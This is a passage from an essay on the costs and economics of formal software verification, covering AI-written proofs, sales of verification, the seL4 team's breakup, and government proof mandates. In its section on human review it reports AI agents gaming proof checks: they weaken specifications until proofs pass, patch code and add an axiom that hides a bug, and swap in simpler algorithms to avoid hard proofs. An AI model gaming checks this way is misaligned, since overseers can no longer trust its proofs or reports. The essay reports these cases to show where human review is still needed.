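The verification burden is the ratio of proof work to coding work, so AI reduces it only if it speeds up proof more than coding. De Moura cites a 100,000-line C compiler that Anthropic's agents wrote in two weeks for under $20,000, and that AI cannot yet prove correct. He expects the gap between code and proof to widen unless verification speeds up as much as code generation does.

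In the backlog example, 4 person-days of coding per release created 20 person-days of proof work, and the one proof engineer supplied 10. If AI lets the programmers write four times as much code and the engineer prove twice as much, each release needs 80 person-days of proof at the old rate and the engineer supplies the equivalent of 20. The shortfall per release grows from 10 person-days to 60. After half a year, the newest version with a complete proof is 20 weeks old, compared with 14 weeks without AI.

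If coding becomes g times faster and proof p times faster, a burden of b becomes b × g / p. Here that is 5 × 4 / 2, or 10. The engineer could originally do only half the work, so she catches up only if proof speeds up at least twice as much as coding. If coding becomes four times faster, proof must become at least eight times faster.

AI might make the engineer fast enough. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes security software that AI agents wrote and proved in SPARK, a version of the Ada language designed for verification. It estimates that the cost of this level of assurance fell by a factor of roughly 20 to 40. If the engineer worked 20 times faster, she could do 200 person-days of proof work per release. Each release needs 80, so the backlog would disappear.

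That assumes everything she does gets faster. Suppose a quarter of the proof work is writing specifications and reviewing them, and AI speeds up only the rest. With four times as much code, each release needs 20 person-days of specification and review, plus 60 of proof writing that AI cuts to 3. She has 10 days and needs 23. The shortfall is now 13, which is worse than before AI arrived, even though her proofs take a twentieth of the time. (The quarter is only an assumption, and if specification took a tenth of the work, she would need about 12 days and nearly keep up.)

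AI eases the hiring problem, though someone still has to tell it what to prove. Kaashoek and Zeldovich ran up to eight agent sessions at once, and a company can rent more agents far more easily than it can find another proof engineer.

A more optimistic argument is that proof saves time overall. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) describes how one person directing AI agents built a system in five weeks, from the application down to the chip design, with machine-checked proofs at each layer. It concludes that verification stops being an overhead at this speed, because so much generated code would be unusable without the proof checker. This is one developer's account of his own project, and he did not build the same system without proofs for comparison. The reasoning is sound for a company that would otherwise have people read all the code, but a company that ships AI-written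 code after a quick test saves no reading by proving it.

### Measuring the burden in tokens

Dougherty has asked researchers to settle the question by publishing how much AI use goes into writing code and how much into proving it correct. The natural unit is the token, a fragment of text a few characters long, because AI companies count and charge for model use in tokens. An agent first writes a program from a given specification and tests it lightly. The same model then proves the program correct. The burden is the number of tokens used for the proof divided by the number used to write and test the program.

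Person-years are a poor unit because people differ in skill, whereas researchers can run the same model on every task. Dougherty guesses that the burden varies by a factor of 3 to 10 between problems in one field, and by 10 to 100 between fields. He has measured it only on toy problems, so he wants researchers to report the spread as well as the average. He also lists benchmark papers that could have published the ratio but didn't, including one he co-wrote.

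Nobody seems to have published token counts for both the code and the proof of a real program yet. Kaashoek and Zeldovich report 235.3 million output tokens for their proof of xv6, but xv6 already existed, so there is no count for its code. Their total is about 35,000 tokens per line of kernel code, including the tokens for building their framework. An agent would have to use about 7,000 tokens to write each line of C for the burden to be as low as 5, which seems unlikely. Measured in tokens, the burden may well be higher than it was for seL4, even though the AI bill was very small.

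Other work also leaves out the cost of writing the programs. *Theorem-Proving Agent over Abstract Syntax Tree* (2026), for example, compares the tokens and money that two proof agents use.

Milnes comes closest, with $150,723 for code and $161,594 for specifications and proofs, a burden of about 1.1. Nearly all of that is his own time, priced at $375,000 a year. He also appears to have divided the hours of the verified version between code and proof by counting lines, which assumes that a line of proof takes as long as a line of code. His unproved version took 309 hours and the verified one another 1,123. Counting all the later hours as proof gives a burden of 3.6, which is too high because some of them went into writing more code. The true burden is probably between 1.1 and 3.6.

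Even a careful token count would miss some of the burden. In *Vero*, agents sometimes avoided a hard proof by replacing the original algorithm with a simpler one that met the same specification. The token count is then low, but the customer may get slower software. Dougherty's measure also takes the specification as given, so it leaves out much of the work people still do.

### What people still have to do

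Someone has to read the theorem, because the proof checker only confirms that the proof establishes it. Claude's zlib theorem covers only data smaller than 1,073,741,824 bytes. Claude chose that limit, which nobody had asked for, because it was enough to complete the proof, and a user with a two-gigabyte file has no guarantee. Lean (2026) later presents a version in which the caller sets the limit. Neither version requires the compressed file to be smaller than the original, so a pair of functions that copied their input would satisfy both, though the tests rule that out here.

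Reading the theorem can take a lot of work. The main xv6 theorem describes what should appear on the screen when a user types certain commands. Its statement depends on 630 definitions, as well as the official model of the processor. The definitions run to 4,627 lines, about 70 per cent of the length of the kernel, although they need rereading only when they change. Milnes estimates that a person has to read about a third of his verified code, and says that reviewing specifications is the step that now limits him.

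People also have to notice when AI has made a specification easier to satisfy. Early in the xv6 project, agents that could edit specifications and proofs in the same file sometimes weakened a specification until the proof went through, occasionally so much that proving it guaranteed nothing about the code. The researchers then moved specifications into separate files that agents were not supposed to edit.

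On another occasion, an agent could not prove a function correct because the function had a bug. The agent missed the bug, changed the code and added an axiom that covered up the problem. A proof checker rejects invalid proofs, as Kleppmann says, but accepts anything that follows from the axioms. The researchers' build therefore lists every axiom behind the final theorem.

That list would not have caught their worst near miss. The theorem about surviving a crash assumed that the disk went back to its original contents at every restart, so it did not show that a user's files would survive. An agent had recorded this assumption in a long design document, but the researchers had not read all of it and found out only when they asked whether all the projects were complete. In *The Prover Is the Judge*, a routine for deriving encryption keys put values in the wrong order and still passed every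 proof obligation. Only weaker checks, such as comparing results with known answers, could catch mistakes of that kind.

AI can take over some of this work. De Moura suggests using a slow but obviously correct program as the specification, and having AI prove that a fast program gives the same results. For binary search, the specification could be a loop that checks each entry in the list for the value. Ye and colleagues let agents challenge a specification by proving that no program could meet it, which exposed several errors that human reviewers had missed. This method catches only specifications that are impossible to meet. It misses those that are too easy, because the proof that a program meets them succeeds.

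## Why do investors, managers and staff let proof work go?

Cheaper proofs matter only to a company that wants them. A manager deciding whether to keep a proof team weighs its cost against what it brings in, which in many companies is very little.

### Who pays for a bug

Software bugs often do most of their damage to customers. The company from the last section expects bugs in one component to cost it $50,000, and a proof would cost $300,000. Suppose the same bugs would also cost its 10,000 customers $200 each in lost work, or $2 million altogether. The proof would then prevent about $2 million of damage, but it would save the company only $50,000, so the company doesn't buy it.

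The customers could solve this by each paying an extra $30, which would cover the whole proof and leave each of them $170 better off. But they would have to know that the product really was safer, and most can't tell. A rival can skip the proof, charge $30 less and describe its product as secure too.

In principle, proofs suffer less from this problem than most claims about quality, because anyone can rerun the proof checker. But the buyer also has to understand the theorem. Mike Dodds writes in Galois' *What Works (and Doesn't) Selling Formal Methods* that he has not read seL4's formal model in detail, and he guesses that most people who use seL4 haven't either. They rely on the summary that the kernel is verified.

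For the proofs of Amazon's LibCrypto, Galois wrote a page of 30 or 40 caveats explaining what the theorems cover. This took a lot of time, and it worked only because the client had technical staff with time to discuss it. Even then, Dodds finds, caveats tend to disappear inside the client's organisation without anyone having to lie. The engineers pass on a simplified version, the chief technology officer hears only the results, and the publicity team announces that the system has no bugs. The public sees much the same announcement whether the proof covers a great deal or almost nothing, so a company gains little by paying for the stronger proof.

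The misunderstanding can also turn a client against proof. Dodds describes clients who are delighted with the result and then find a serious bug three months later. The proof may not have covered that part of the system, or the client may have changed something the proof relied on, but by then even an accurate explanation sounds like an excuse.

### What clients say on sales calls

Dodds sells verification for Galois and says he loves it, but most of his many sales calls ended without a project. He thinks engineers are mostly rational about costs and benefits, rather than ignorant or conservative, and that many proofs aren't worth the money to them.

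A common obstacle is that the benefit of proof work comes late. When a client asks what it would get for a given sum in a given number of months, the answer is often a few definitions. Dodds then asks for four times as long and eight times the money, and most of these clients don't call back. Engineers typically write definitions, then prove lemmas, and reach the main theorem only at the end, so the client pays for most of the work before it has much to show for it. A handful of tests, by contrast, may find a bug on the first day.

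(This is a bit too harsh on proofs. The seL4 team, for example, could fix bugs as the verification turned them up. But the guarantee that no others were left still came last.)

A late benefit is worth less than an early one because the project may not survive long enough to deliver it. Suppose a proof takes two years and costs $250,000 each half-year, paid in advance. A finished proof is worth $1.5 million, which is a good return on $1 million. But in each half-year there is a 20 per cent chance that the company ends the project by dropping or rewriting the component. The chance of finishing is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41 per cent, so the expected benefit is about $614,000. The expected cost is about $738,000, since the company stops paying if the project ends early. On average, the company loses about $124,000.

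Now suppose the company spends the same money on testing, with the same total benefit and risk, and only the timing of the benefit differs. It receives a quarter of the benefit at the end of each half-year that the component survives. The expected benefit is then about $886,000, and the company gains $148,000 on average.

A young company may change its product several times in two years, so its investors have good reason to prefer spending that pays off early. This is probably the best argument for Dougherty's claim that investors press firms to fire proof engineers, although Dodds doesn't mention investors.

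A second obstacle is that many clients do not want fewer bugs. Dodds writes that they have "priced in the existence of bugs and security flaws", and that further improvement is worth basically nothing to them. He was surprised to find this even among makers of things that fly or drive. Some of them design the whole system to keep working when a part fails.

A Galois colleague of his spoke to a leader at one such manufacturer. The company believed its product was already more reliable and secure than its competitor's, and it did not win or lose sales on either quality. A new verification tool would mean training, extra engineering and slower development, with nothing in return. It could instead spend the money on a feature customers had asked for, another developer or cleaning up old code.

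The third obstacle is that cheaper ways to find bugs are often still unused. Code review, documentation, automated tests and fuzzing (running a program on large numbers of random inputs) all cost much less than a proof. When clients with no test suite ask whether a proof is the best use of their money, Dodds finds it hard to say yes. Tests are also easier to staff and more predictable, and for the price of one proof the client could probably try several methods or cover several parts of the system.

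Writing from a programmer's perspective, Wayne also argues that getting from 90 to 99 per cent correct is much easier than getting from 99 to 100, and that most companies can stop well short of 100. He cites Cleanroom, a method that relies on careful documentation and heavy code review without machine-checked proofs. Done properly, it leaves fewer than one bug per thousand lines, and teams that use it take no longer to deliver than others.

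Proof therefore tends to come last. LibCrypto's code came from OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, through Google's version, BoringSSL. Experts had audited the code for years before Galois proved anything about it. Dodds calls this gold plating. It limits the market for proof to a few critical components owned by rich and very cautious organisations.

All this is Dodds's recollection as a seller, and he doesn't say how many calls he took part in or how often he heard each objection. But the companies that talk to Galois are probably keener on verification than most, so the rest of the industry may well be even less willing to pay.

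His talk also came before the large AI-assisted proofs of 2026. Cheap, fast proofs would win over some of the clients who disliked the price and the wait, but they would do little to persuade the manufacturer that expected no extra sales from a more reliable product.

### Why the same manufacturer pays for compliance tests

That manufacturer did care about compliance testing, because a certification scheme requires it before the product can go on sale. Its engineers write millions of tests, mostly by hand, even though the work exhausts them, slows releases, makes the company less flexible and is hard to staff.

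Dougherty expects a product team to make nearly the same complaints about proof engineers. In *Please measure verification burden*, he mentions a similar cost of doing business: companies that supply software to federally insured banks in the United States have to pay for SOC 2 audits, which examine a supplier's security controls.

This supports the idea of requiring proofs before sale, since an investor who wanted to fire the proof engineers would then be asking the company to stop selling. The engineers would be as slow as before, but so would those of every competitor under the same rule, so no firm would lose customers just because it waited for its proof. (A foreign competitor outside the rule could still get ahead.)

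It also suggests how such a rule could fail. A company that sees a test as a condition of entry will meet the rule as cheaply as possible and has no reason to do more. It would save money by choosing an easy specification, like the one for binary search that a program could meet by always returning −1, and customers who cannot read theorems would not object. The regulator would therefore have to judge the specification as well as check that a proof exists.

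Existing rules can discourage proof. Dodds notes that certification often requires particular kinds of testing, so a company that proves its software correct may have to write the tests as well. If the tests cost $2 million and a proof costs $1.5 million, the company saves $500,000 when the regulator accepts the proof instead of the tests. If the regulator still requires the tests, the proof adds $1.5 million to the company's costs. A regulator could therefore make some proofs profitable, without requiring any, by accepting them in place of tests that companies already have to pay for.

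### Where companies do pay

Some companies employ proof engineers without any such rule. *Proofs in the Wild* (Dodds, 2024) describes the team at Amazon Web Services as the largest and most public. Meta also has a team, as do blockchain companies, US government contractors and hardware companies, of which Intel is the most famous.

| Method | Examples | Strength | Main limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
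| Automatic analysis of code | Meta's Infer, Amazon's Zelkova | Covers millions of lines, and ordinary engineers can use it | Checks only a few properties, misses some faults and raises false alarms |
| Model checking, which examines a small system exhaustively | Arithmetic units in processors, encryption routines | Runs without human help | Works only on very small systems |
| Proofs that experts write in a proof assistant | seL4, LibCrypto | Can establish deep properties | Expensive for each line, and again for each change |

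Economics explains some of this pattern. A processor's arithmetic unit is small, and its specification is ordinary arithmetic, which does not change. A chip maker usually cannot fix a faulty circuit with a software update, as an app maker could, so it may have to replace the chips at its own expense. Because it pays for more of the damage its bugs do than an app maker does, it has more reason to pay for a proof.

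Companies also adopt methods that pay off quickly. In *The Business Case for Formal Methods*, Wayne recommends checking designs before writing the code. An engineer describes the design in a language such as TLA+, and a model checker searches the possible sequences of events for one that breaks a stated rule.

Wayne's demonstration is a market in carbon credits. Acme offers the same credit to two companies, Nologo and Brandco. Brandco accepts and owns the credit. Then Nologo accepts Acme's earlier offer, and the credit moves from Brandco to Nologo, although Brandco never offered it to anyone. Testers could easily miss this fault because it takes three companies and four steps to appear. Wayne wrote the description in five minutes, and the checker found the fault in two seconds.

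Wayne's examples from industry show similar returns. At eSpark Learning, two engineers had to rebuild a large system for an important customer. Two days of TLA+ work caught several serious bugs, and Wayne says this saved $200,000 a year in revenue and $100,000 a year in maintenance. At Rackspace, a design check on a system already in use found a fault so serious that the team had to redo a year's work. An Amazon engineer estimated that modelling had cut two months from a four-month schedule.

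Wayne led the eSpark project and sells training in these methods, so he has reason to choose flattering cases. Still, his examples fit what Dodds learned on his calls. A company that would turn down a two-year proof may willingly pay for two days of design checking. But checking a design does not show that the code follows it, and Wayne warns that companies that need to be certain of this must use other tools and spend much more.

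### "Proofs, users; pick one"

Dougherty's staffing argument is separate from the economics. If he is right, even a company that can afford proofs would struggle to keep staff who care about users.

Employees help choose their future colleagues, and they tend to favour people who admire the same things. Most proof engineers also share an academic background. Dodds guesses, with low confidence, that fewer than 1,000 engineers in American industry work mainly on proofs, and many of them have doctorates. Kleppmann says that writing such proofs takes PhD-level training. A company that wants a proof team therefore has to recruit largely from universities, where people value proving a difficult theorem more than satisfying a customer.

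Amazon is a counterexample. It has an enormous number of users and the largest proof team Dodds knows of, and he thinks the verified parts of LibCrypto may be the most heavily used verified code ever. Amazon can have both partly because it doesn't have to mix the two kinds of people in one team. It hired Galois for LibCrypto, and tools like Zelkova let engineers benefit from logic without writing proofs themselves.

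Galois seems to fit Dougherty's description of a company that cares about proofs. It has about 110 people and works mostly for parts of the US government, with some commercial clients. Its employees own it, so there are no outside shareholders to demand that it fire its proof engineers, but it has difficulty finding clients.

Buying proofs from a specialist is a fairly good answer to the staffing problem, but a contractor is easier to drop than an employee. The client can choose not to renew the contract, and a law against firing proof engineers would not apply.

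### Ethereum and Cardano

Dougherty supports his staffing claim by comparing Ethereum with Cardano. Both are blockchains, shared records of transactions that also run small programs called smart contracts. Ethereum has a programming language meant to feel familiar to web developers. Former members of the Ethereum team started Cardano and aimed to build it on published research and formal verification. If proof attracted customers, Cardano should have gained on Ethereum, especially since hackers have stolen hundreds of millions of dollars from programs on Ethereum, but it has stayed far behind.

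The first problem with Dougherty's comparison is that it uses the price of a single coin, which depends on how many coins exist. A currency with 100 million coins at $1,000 each has the same total value as one with 100 billion coins at $1 each. Cardano has far more coins than Ethereum, so the price per coin exaggerates the gap, though Ethereum is still worth much more in total.

The head start matters more. People build programs where there are already users, and users go where there are already programs, so the blockchain that arrives first can keep its lead over a better one. Dougherty concedes this, and two cases are too few to show how much of the difference the head start leaves unexplained. A useful comparison would need several pairs of projects that started at about the same time with similar funding, where only one project in each pair used proofs.

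Even a fair comparison of the two projects' value would be weak evidence about their staff, because Ethereum might be ahead for other reasons, such as its programming language, marketing or investors. Dougherty's impression of the two communities is more relevant, but it is only an impression.

The case does fit Dodds's point about priced-in bugs. Most thefts from smart contracts exploit mistakes in programs written by people other than the blockchain's developers, so a proof about the blockchain itself would not have prevented them. The losses fell mainly on users of those programs, and enough people kept using Ethereum for it to stay ahead.

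### The group behind seL4

Dodds points out that seL4, CompCert and the verified cryptographic library HACL* were all funded as research. A research funder, rather than a customer, decides whether such projects continue, and seL4's funder stopped funding it.

In 2015 NICTA, where the Trustworthy Systems group had built seL4, became part of Data61, the digital arm of Australia's national research agency, CSIRO. The group said it still brought in millions of dollars a year from outside, including from DARPA, the US military's research agency, and the security company HENSOLDT Cyber, but over two years Data61 cut it from more than 50 people to fewer than 20. iTnews' *Data61 dismantles research group behind seL4 secure OS* reports that in May 2021 CSIRO told the remaining staff it would move them to AI projects or let them go.

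A CSIRO spokesperson told InnovationAus that formal methods were a mature area, now well supported outside the agency, and that CSIRO would focus on cybersecurity and newer subjects such as "Trustworthy AI". The government had just put $124 million of new money into AI. InnovationAus' *CSIRO boss explains why seL4 team was dumped* reports that CSIRO's chief executive, Larry Marshall, later gave senators commercial reasons too. He saw little chance to build an industry on seL4 because it was mature and open-source, and CSIRO had concluded that founding a company around it in Australia was not really feasible.

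On his blog microkerneldude (2021), Gernot Heiser, a professor at the University of New South Wales (UNSW) and one of seL4's developers, rejected the claim that the technology was mature enough to need no more research. In *There's more to it, Dr Marshall* (2021), he added that Data61 had promised its partners that it would complete current projects, although nobody else at CSIRO knew the technology well enough to do so. Heiser is hardly neutral, and he titled a later post about CSIRO's statements *Dishonest and Contradictory* (2021). But Marshall also confirmed that the group had outstanding contracts, which UNSW would take over.

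Some organisations did want the work. UNSW stepped in with six months of funding less than two weeks after CSIRO's announcement, according to iTnews' *UNSW gives dumped Data61 seL4 research group funding lifeline*. Brookes' *China, Singapore line up for dumped CSIRO seL4 team* reported that the Chinese electric car maker Li Auto and Singapore's research agency A*STAR had expressed interest in acquiring the team.

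CSIRO seems to have dropped its celebrated proof team mainly because its research priorities changed. The wider restructuring affected up to 70 people in several groups, so it cut other work too. The case partly resembles Dougherty's story, since part of the reason was commercial. But CSIRO had no investors, and its stated reasons did not include proofs being too slow or the team getting on badly with product staff.

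Marshall's point about open-source software also concerns who benefits from a proof. Anyone can use seL4 for free, so a car maker in China can gain from the proof while the agency that paid for it earns nothing. For a public research agency, that might be a reason to fund the work, since companies won't. But CSIRO judged the work partly on whether it could produce an Australian company, and by that standard, free software that helps everyone looks like a poor investment.

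A law against firing proof engineers would have changed little here, because CSIRO could have moved the whole group to AI projects, which would also have stopped the work on seL4. A rule requiring proofs for certain products might have done more, by giving companies that build on seL4 a reason to pay for the group's work.

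## What happened when governments required or rewarded proofs?

Governments have required or rewarded proofs since the 1980s, for military computers, warships, a nuclear power station, aircraft and trains. Some rules made formal methods, which are mathematical techniques for specifying and checking software, a condition of a sale or a licence. Others let companies submit proofs in place of required tests. Engineers usually managed to produce the proofs, but several of the rules did not last.

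### The Orange Book

The US Department of Defense published its Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria, known as the Orange Book, in August 1983. The department made a revised version a military standard in December 1985, which turned the book into a requirement for defence systems, according to the National Academies' *Computers at Risk* (1991). The National Computer Security Center, part of the National Security Agency, evaluated products against the book and published a list of those that passed, with their grades. The grades, from D up to A1, indicated how far buyers could trust a system to keep classified information from people without clearance.

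Only A1 required a vendor to verify its design formally. The vendor wrote a mathematical model of the security policy, with rules such as "a program holding secret data may not write to an unclassified file". It then wrote a formal specification of the design and showed, by a mix of proof and informal argument, that the design satisfied the policy. An informal argument was enough to show that the code matched the design.

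Richard Smith worked on LOCK, a secure system built under a US government contract, and describes the process in *TCSEC* (Smith, 2013). The engineers wrote descriptions of the design, translated them into a formal language called Gypsy, and wrote the security policy in Gypsy too. They then compared the descriptions with the source code. For binary search, this process would have meant proving that repeated halving finds the right entry, then having a person check that the code seemed to do the same. The midpoint fault could easily have survived, because it exists only in the code.

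LOCK's contract required the team to keep detailed records of its working time. Between 1987 and 1992, the A1 assurance work added about 58 per cent to the cost of developing the security-critical software. That is a verification burden of about 0.6, compared with roughly 5 for seL4. LOCK's burden was probably lower mainly because nobody had to prove anything about its code.

Only a handful of products ever reached A1, though many defence suppliers could have absorbed an extra 58 per cent. A vendor could usually get to C1 or C2 with simple changes to a product it already sold, without breaking its customers' applications. The B classes required larger changes and broke more applications. For A1 the vendor had to design and build a system from scratch, then find enough buyers who wanted that much security and would give up their existing software to get it. Digital Equipment Corporation cancelled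 its A1 project, a secure kernel for its VAX computers, after years of work.

Evaluation made the problem worse. *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner, 2015) describes it as slow and costly for commercial vendors. *Musings on a Book of Orange*, a retrospective on the scheme, describes it the same way and says people are still arguing over evaluations that take too long.

If an evaluation takes three years and the vendor releases a new version every year, the rating applies to a version three releases old by the time it arrives. A careful buyer must then choose between old software with a rating and new software without one. If the vendor fixes a security hole in the rated version, the evaluators have not examined the corrected code. This is the same backlog as in the worked example, but here the vendor waits for the government's evaluators as well as its own proof engineers.

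In the late 1990s the Common Criteria began to replace the Orange Book. They have seven levels of assurance, and only the top one requires a formally verified design. Governments let vendors choose how much assurance to provide. Vendors also write the list of security claims that the evaluators check, so a high rating may cover narrow claims. The number of evaluations completed each year has risen steeply since the first in 1984, according to Cryptosmith's *Computer Security Product Evaluations*, but the great majority have been at levels that need no proof.

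### Defence Standard 00-55

In 1991 the UK's Ministry of Defence tried a stricter rule that specified the methods suppliers had to use. Its Interim Defence Standard 00-55 required a formal specification and a formal design for safety-critical software, along with formal arguments linking the specification to the design and the design to the code. Some suppliers protested that this was unrealistic with the technology of the time.

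One supplier did the proofs and kept good records. In *The Value of Verification* (1999) and, more fully, *Is Proof More Cost-Effective Than Testing?* (2000), King, Hammond and colleagues describe what they believe was the first project completed under the 1991 standard. The product, SHOLIS, warns a ship's crew when conditions are outside the limits for a helicopter to take off or land. Praxis wrote the software in the SPARK version of Ada, and the whole effort took 19 person-years.

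Praxis did two separate kinds of proof. The engineers first wrote a specification in Z, a mathematical notation, and then wrote about 150 proofs about it by hand, covering 500 pages. Most of these proofs concerned preconditions, which meant the engineer had to show that each operation has a valid result in every situation where the crew may use it. For example, an operation that raises a setting by one has no valid result when the setting is already at its upper limit, so the specification is missing a case. Other proofs exposed operations whose results contradicted an invariant. In about four cases the invariant itself was wrong, because the engineers had overlooked legitimate situations in which it did not hold.

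Later, the engineers used software tools to prove properties of the code. The tools generated about 9,000 proof obligations, of which 3,100 concerned what the program should do and 5,900 the absence of run-time errors such as overflow. (King and colleagues' example of overflow is the expression (A + B) / 2, which causes the midpoint fault in binary search.) An automatic tool proved 6,800 of the obligations, and the engineers proved nearly all the rest with an interactive prover.

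The team also counted the faults found in each phase of the project. These figures come from *The Value of Verification* by King, Hammond and colleagues. The last column divides each phase's share of the faults by its share of the effort.

| Phase | Faults found (%) | Effort (%) | Faults per unit of effort |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Proof of the Z specification | 16 | 2.5 | 6.4 |
| System validation test | 21.5 | 9.5 | 2.3 |
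| Proof of the code | 5.5 | 4 | 1.4 |
| Integration test | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Unit test | 16 | 25 | 0.6 |
| Acceptance test | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.3 |

Proofs about the specification found about ten times as many faults per day of work as unit tests, which check small pieces of code separately. That comparison is biased toward proof because the Z proofs came first, when the easiest faults had not yet been found. The project also allows a fairer comparison. While the proof engineers worked on the Z specification, a separate team at Praxis studied the same document to write about 300 pages of system tests. The two teams put in similar amounts of work, but the proof engineers found 50 faults in the specification and the test writers found four, even though both teams had already reviewed it formally.

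King and colleagues think this happened because the proof engineers had to understand the specification more deeply than anyone else. In several cases the proof succeeded, but the engineer noticed while writing it that the specification described the wrong behavior. So slow, careful reading deserves some of the credit. That matters for a company planning to have AI write its proofs, because an automatic prover would have discharged those obligations without revealing the mistakes in the specification.

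Code proof looks less effective in the table, partly because most unit testing was already finished. King and colleagues sampled some of the faults that unit tests had found and confirmed that code proof would have caught them too. Proof also found a sequence of events that broke one of the system's invariants, and a developer then put the real system into an invalid state by pressing a few buttons. But testing found errors in two small but critical calculations that proof could not have found, because the SPARK tools did not model rounding.

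The figures also leave out the effort of writing the specification, on the grounds that Praxis would have written one in Z anyway. A company that normally writes its requirements in English would have to count at least some of that effort. Specification took 5 per cent of the effort and found 3.5 per cent of the faults. Adding it to the Z proofs lowers their score from 6.4 to 2.6, only slightly better than system validation testing. But the company would have had to write some kind of specification anyway, so the true advantage for a newcomer to Z probably lies between 2.6 and 6.4.

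Nobody analysed how serious the 330 faults in the 2000 paper were. They come from one project, and King and colleagues admit that this is too few to be conclusive. Three of the four worked for Praxis, which owned the SPARK tools. Ladkin (2016), in *Data on Proof effectiveness from real projects*, points out that the methods have improved since, so a modern project might do better.

Even so, SHOLIS is good evidence that required proofs need not take excessive effort. The proofs took about 6.5 per cent of the effort, or a little over one person-year, while design, coding and testing took 56.5 per cent, so the burden was only about 0.1. The engineers kept it low by proving less than the seL4 team did. They proved full correctness only for the most critical parts and mostly checked the rest for run-time errors. They did not check the Z proofs by machine. SPARK also forbids pointers and recursion,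 which make proofs hard, and SHOLIS ran as a single process on a single processor. King and colleagues doubt they could have achieved as much on a heavily distributed system.

The Ministry of Defence demanded the proofs but never reviewed any of them. A separate team at Praxis reviewed a sample of the Z proofs and found only typing errors, so the supplier seems to have done honest work.

The Ministry later replaced the standard's prescriptions with goal-based rules, which state what a supplier must achieve and let it choose the methods. The supplier presents a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The evidence may include a proof, but the rules do not require one.

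Rushby (2011), in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, compares detailed standards with safety cases. Detailed standards preserve the experience of a whole industry, but they change slowly and can hold back better methods. A safety case can fit a particular system closely, perhaps at lower cost, but it depends heavily on the people who write and review it. After a British Nimrod military aircraft crashed in 2006, an independent review found its safety case worthless. That case covered the whole aircraft, not just its software, but any regulator who accepts a supplier's own argument runs the same risk.

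### Darlington

Canada's nuclear regulator had no rule about proofs when it began to insist on a proof at the Darlington nuclear station, east of Toronto. Each of the station's four reactors has two independent shutdown systems. One drops neutron-absorbing rods into the core, and the other injects liquid poison into the moderator, the fluid that slows the neutrons (Craigen, Gerhart and Ralston, 1994). In 1982 the operator, Ontario Hydro, chose to let computers decide when to trigger these systems, which no Canadian station had done before.

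By 1987 the software had been written and extensively tested, but the regulator, the Atomic Energy Control Board, did not trust it. In *Parnas Tables*, Bill Kelly, who worked on the verification, lists the regulator's concerns: the software worked but was not of high quality, many of the design documents did not exist, and there was no agreed standard for judging safety-critical software. Ontario Hydro tried one verification method, which the regulator judged inadequate. The regulator then asked David Parnas, a computer scientist, for advice.

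Wassyng, Lawford and Maibaum (2011), in *Software Certification Experience in the Canadian Nuclear Industry*, describe the procedure he proposed:

1. Ontario Hydro and the reactor's manufacturer wrote a mathematically precise account of what each shutdown system should do, in the form of tables.
2. A team of analysts turned each piece of the program into a table showing how its outputs depend on its inputs.
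3. A separate team compared the two sets of tables. Wherever they differed, the analysts worked out whether the difference changed what the system would do.
4. The companies presented the results to the regulator in meetings that an independent consultant chaired.

A simple table for a reactor's power alarm might have two rows. If the measured power is at or above the limit, the output is "shut down", and otherwise it is "keep running". If the output in the table from the code is "shut down" only when the power is above the limit, the two tables differ only when the power equals the limit. Someone then has to decide whether that difference matters. The analyst can also find gaps in a table by checking that its rows cover every possible input.

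The analysts did nearly all of this by hand. Kelly recalls working 60 to 70 hours a week for a year. The tables for one fairly complex routine with only 34 executable lines filled about 21 pages, and the complete set filled 24 two-inch binders.

Kelly put the cost at about $18 million, based on roughly 60 people working 60 hours a week for 52 weeks at $100 an hour. That is about $900 a line for the software's 7,000 lines of FORTRAN and 13,000 of Pascal. Elsewhere he puts the total at more than $30 million.

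Ontario Hydro agreed reluctantly, and Kelly's other figures help explain why. He estimated that the station had cost at least $8 billion. At 8 per cent a year, the interest came to about $1.8 million a day, and the station could earn nothing until it had a licence. Ten days of interest would have paid for the entire $18 million verification, so no investor or manager could sensibly have argued for dismissing the analysts. But a regulator that holds up a finished product also adds to these interest costs, and Wassyng and colleagues write that the delay proved extremely costly.

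In 1990 the regulator was satisfied that the systems would work safely and granted a conditional licence for a fixed number of years. It also barred changes to the shutdown software, because it thought any change would mean repeating the whole verification. Ontario Hydro had to redesign both systems so that engineers could modify them safely. According to Kelly, the company's view was that the regulator had made it prove the software correct and then rewrite it.

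Kelly concluded that the spending had not increased safety. He also thought the procedure ignored real dangers in the compiler, the timing and the arithmetic, all parts of the trusted base. He may be right, since careful testing had come first and might have left few serious faults to find. But the regulator, which had been unable to judge whether the software was safe, could do so by the end. A licensing authority may reasonably pay for that confidence as well as for repairs, or require the utility to pay, as it did here.

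Wassyng and colleagues are more positive, mainly because of the redesign that followed. The company specified the requirements and the design in tables from the start, and verified the work in smaller steps. Programmers confined each likely change to a single module. They also gave constants a permitted range, so that an engineer could change a value within that range without new verification. Such a design shortens proof repair, and the company had good reason to adopt it because its existing software was frozen.

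The regulator also changed its own methods, following the development process and then auditing part of the finished product rather than checking everything. The company could not predict which part would be audited, so it had to do all the work properly. If a company had done poor work in a fifth of its modules and the regulator examined ten modules at random, the chance of missing every bad one would be 0.8 to the power of ten, or about 11 per cent.

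This worked partly because the regulator had few companies to deal with and could spend time on each. Wassyng and Lawford (2003) add that Canadian plants must keep safety systems separate from ordinary plant operation, which keeps the critical software small. Wassyng worked on the original verification, so he is not a neutral judge of it. Still, Ontario's nuclear operator kept using the method. The method's biggest handicap was the reputation of the original verification. According to Lawford and Wassyng, people still cite its cost when they want to dismiss tables altogether.

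### Aviation

Aircraft regulators let companies use proofs to save money. Companies usually follow a standard called DO-178 to get software approved for commercial aircraft. Rushby reports that its 1992 edition, DO-178B, lists 66 objectives for the most critical software and 28 for the lowest level that has any objectives. Most concern reviews, tests and documents. The US Federal Aviation Administration accepts the standard as "a means, but not the only means" of winning approval.

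The testing is expensive. According to *Testing or Formal Verification* (Moy, Ledinot and colleagues from Airbus and elsewhere, 2013), some projects spend up to seven times as much on verification as on everything else in development. The next edition, DO-178C, came out at the end of 2011 with a supplement, DO-333, that allows but does not require companies to replace some of these tests with formal verification.

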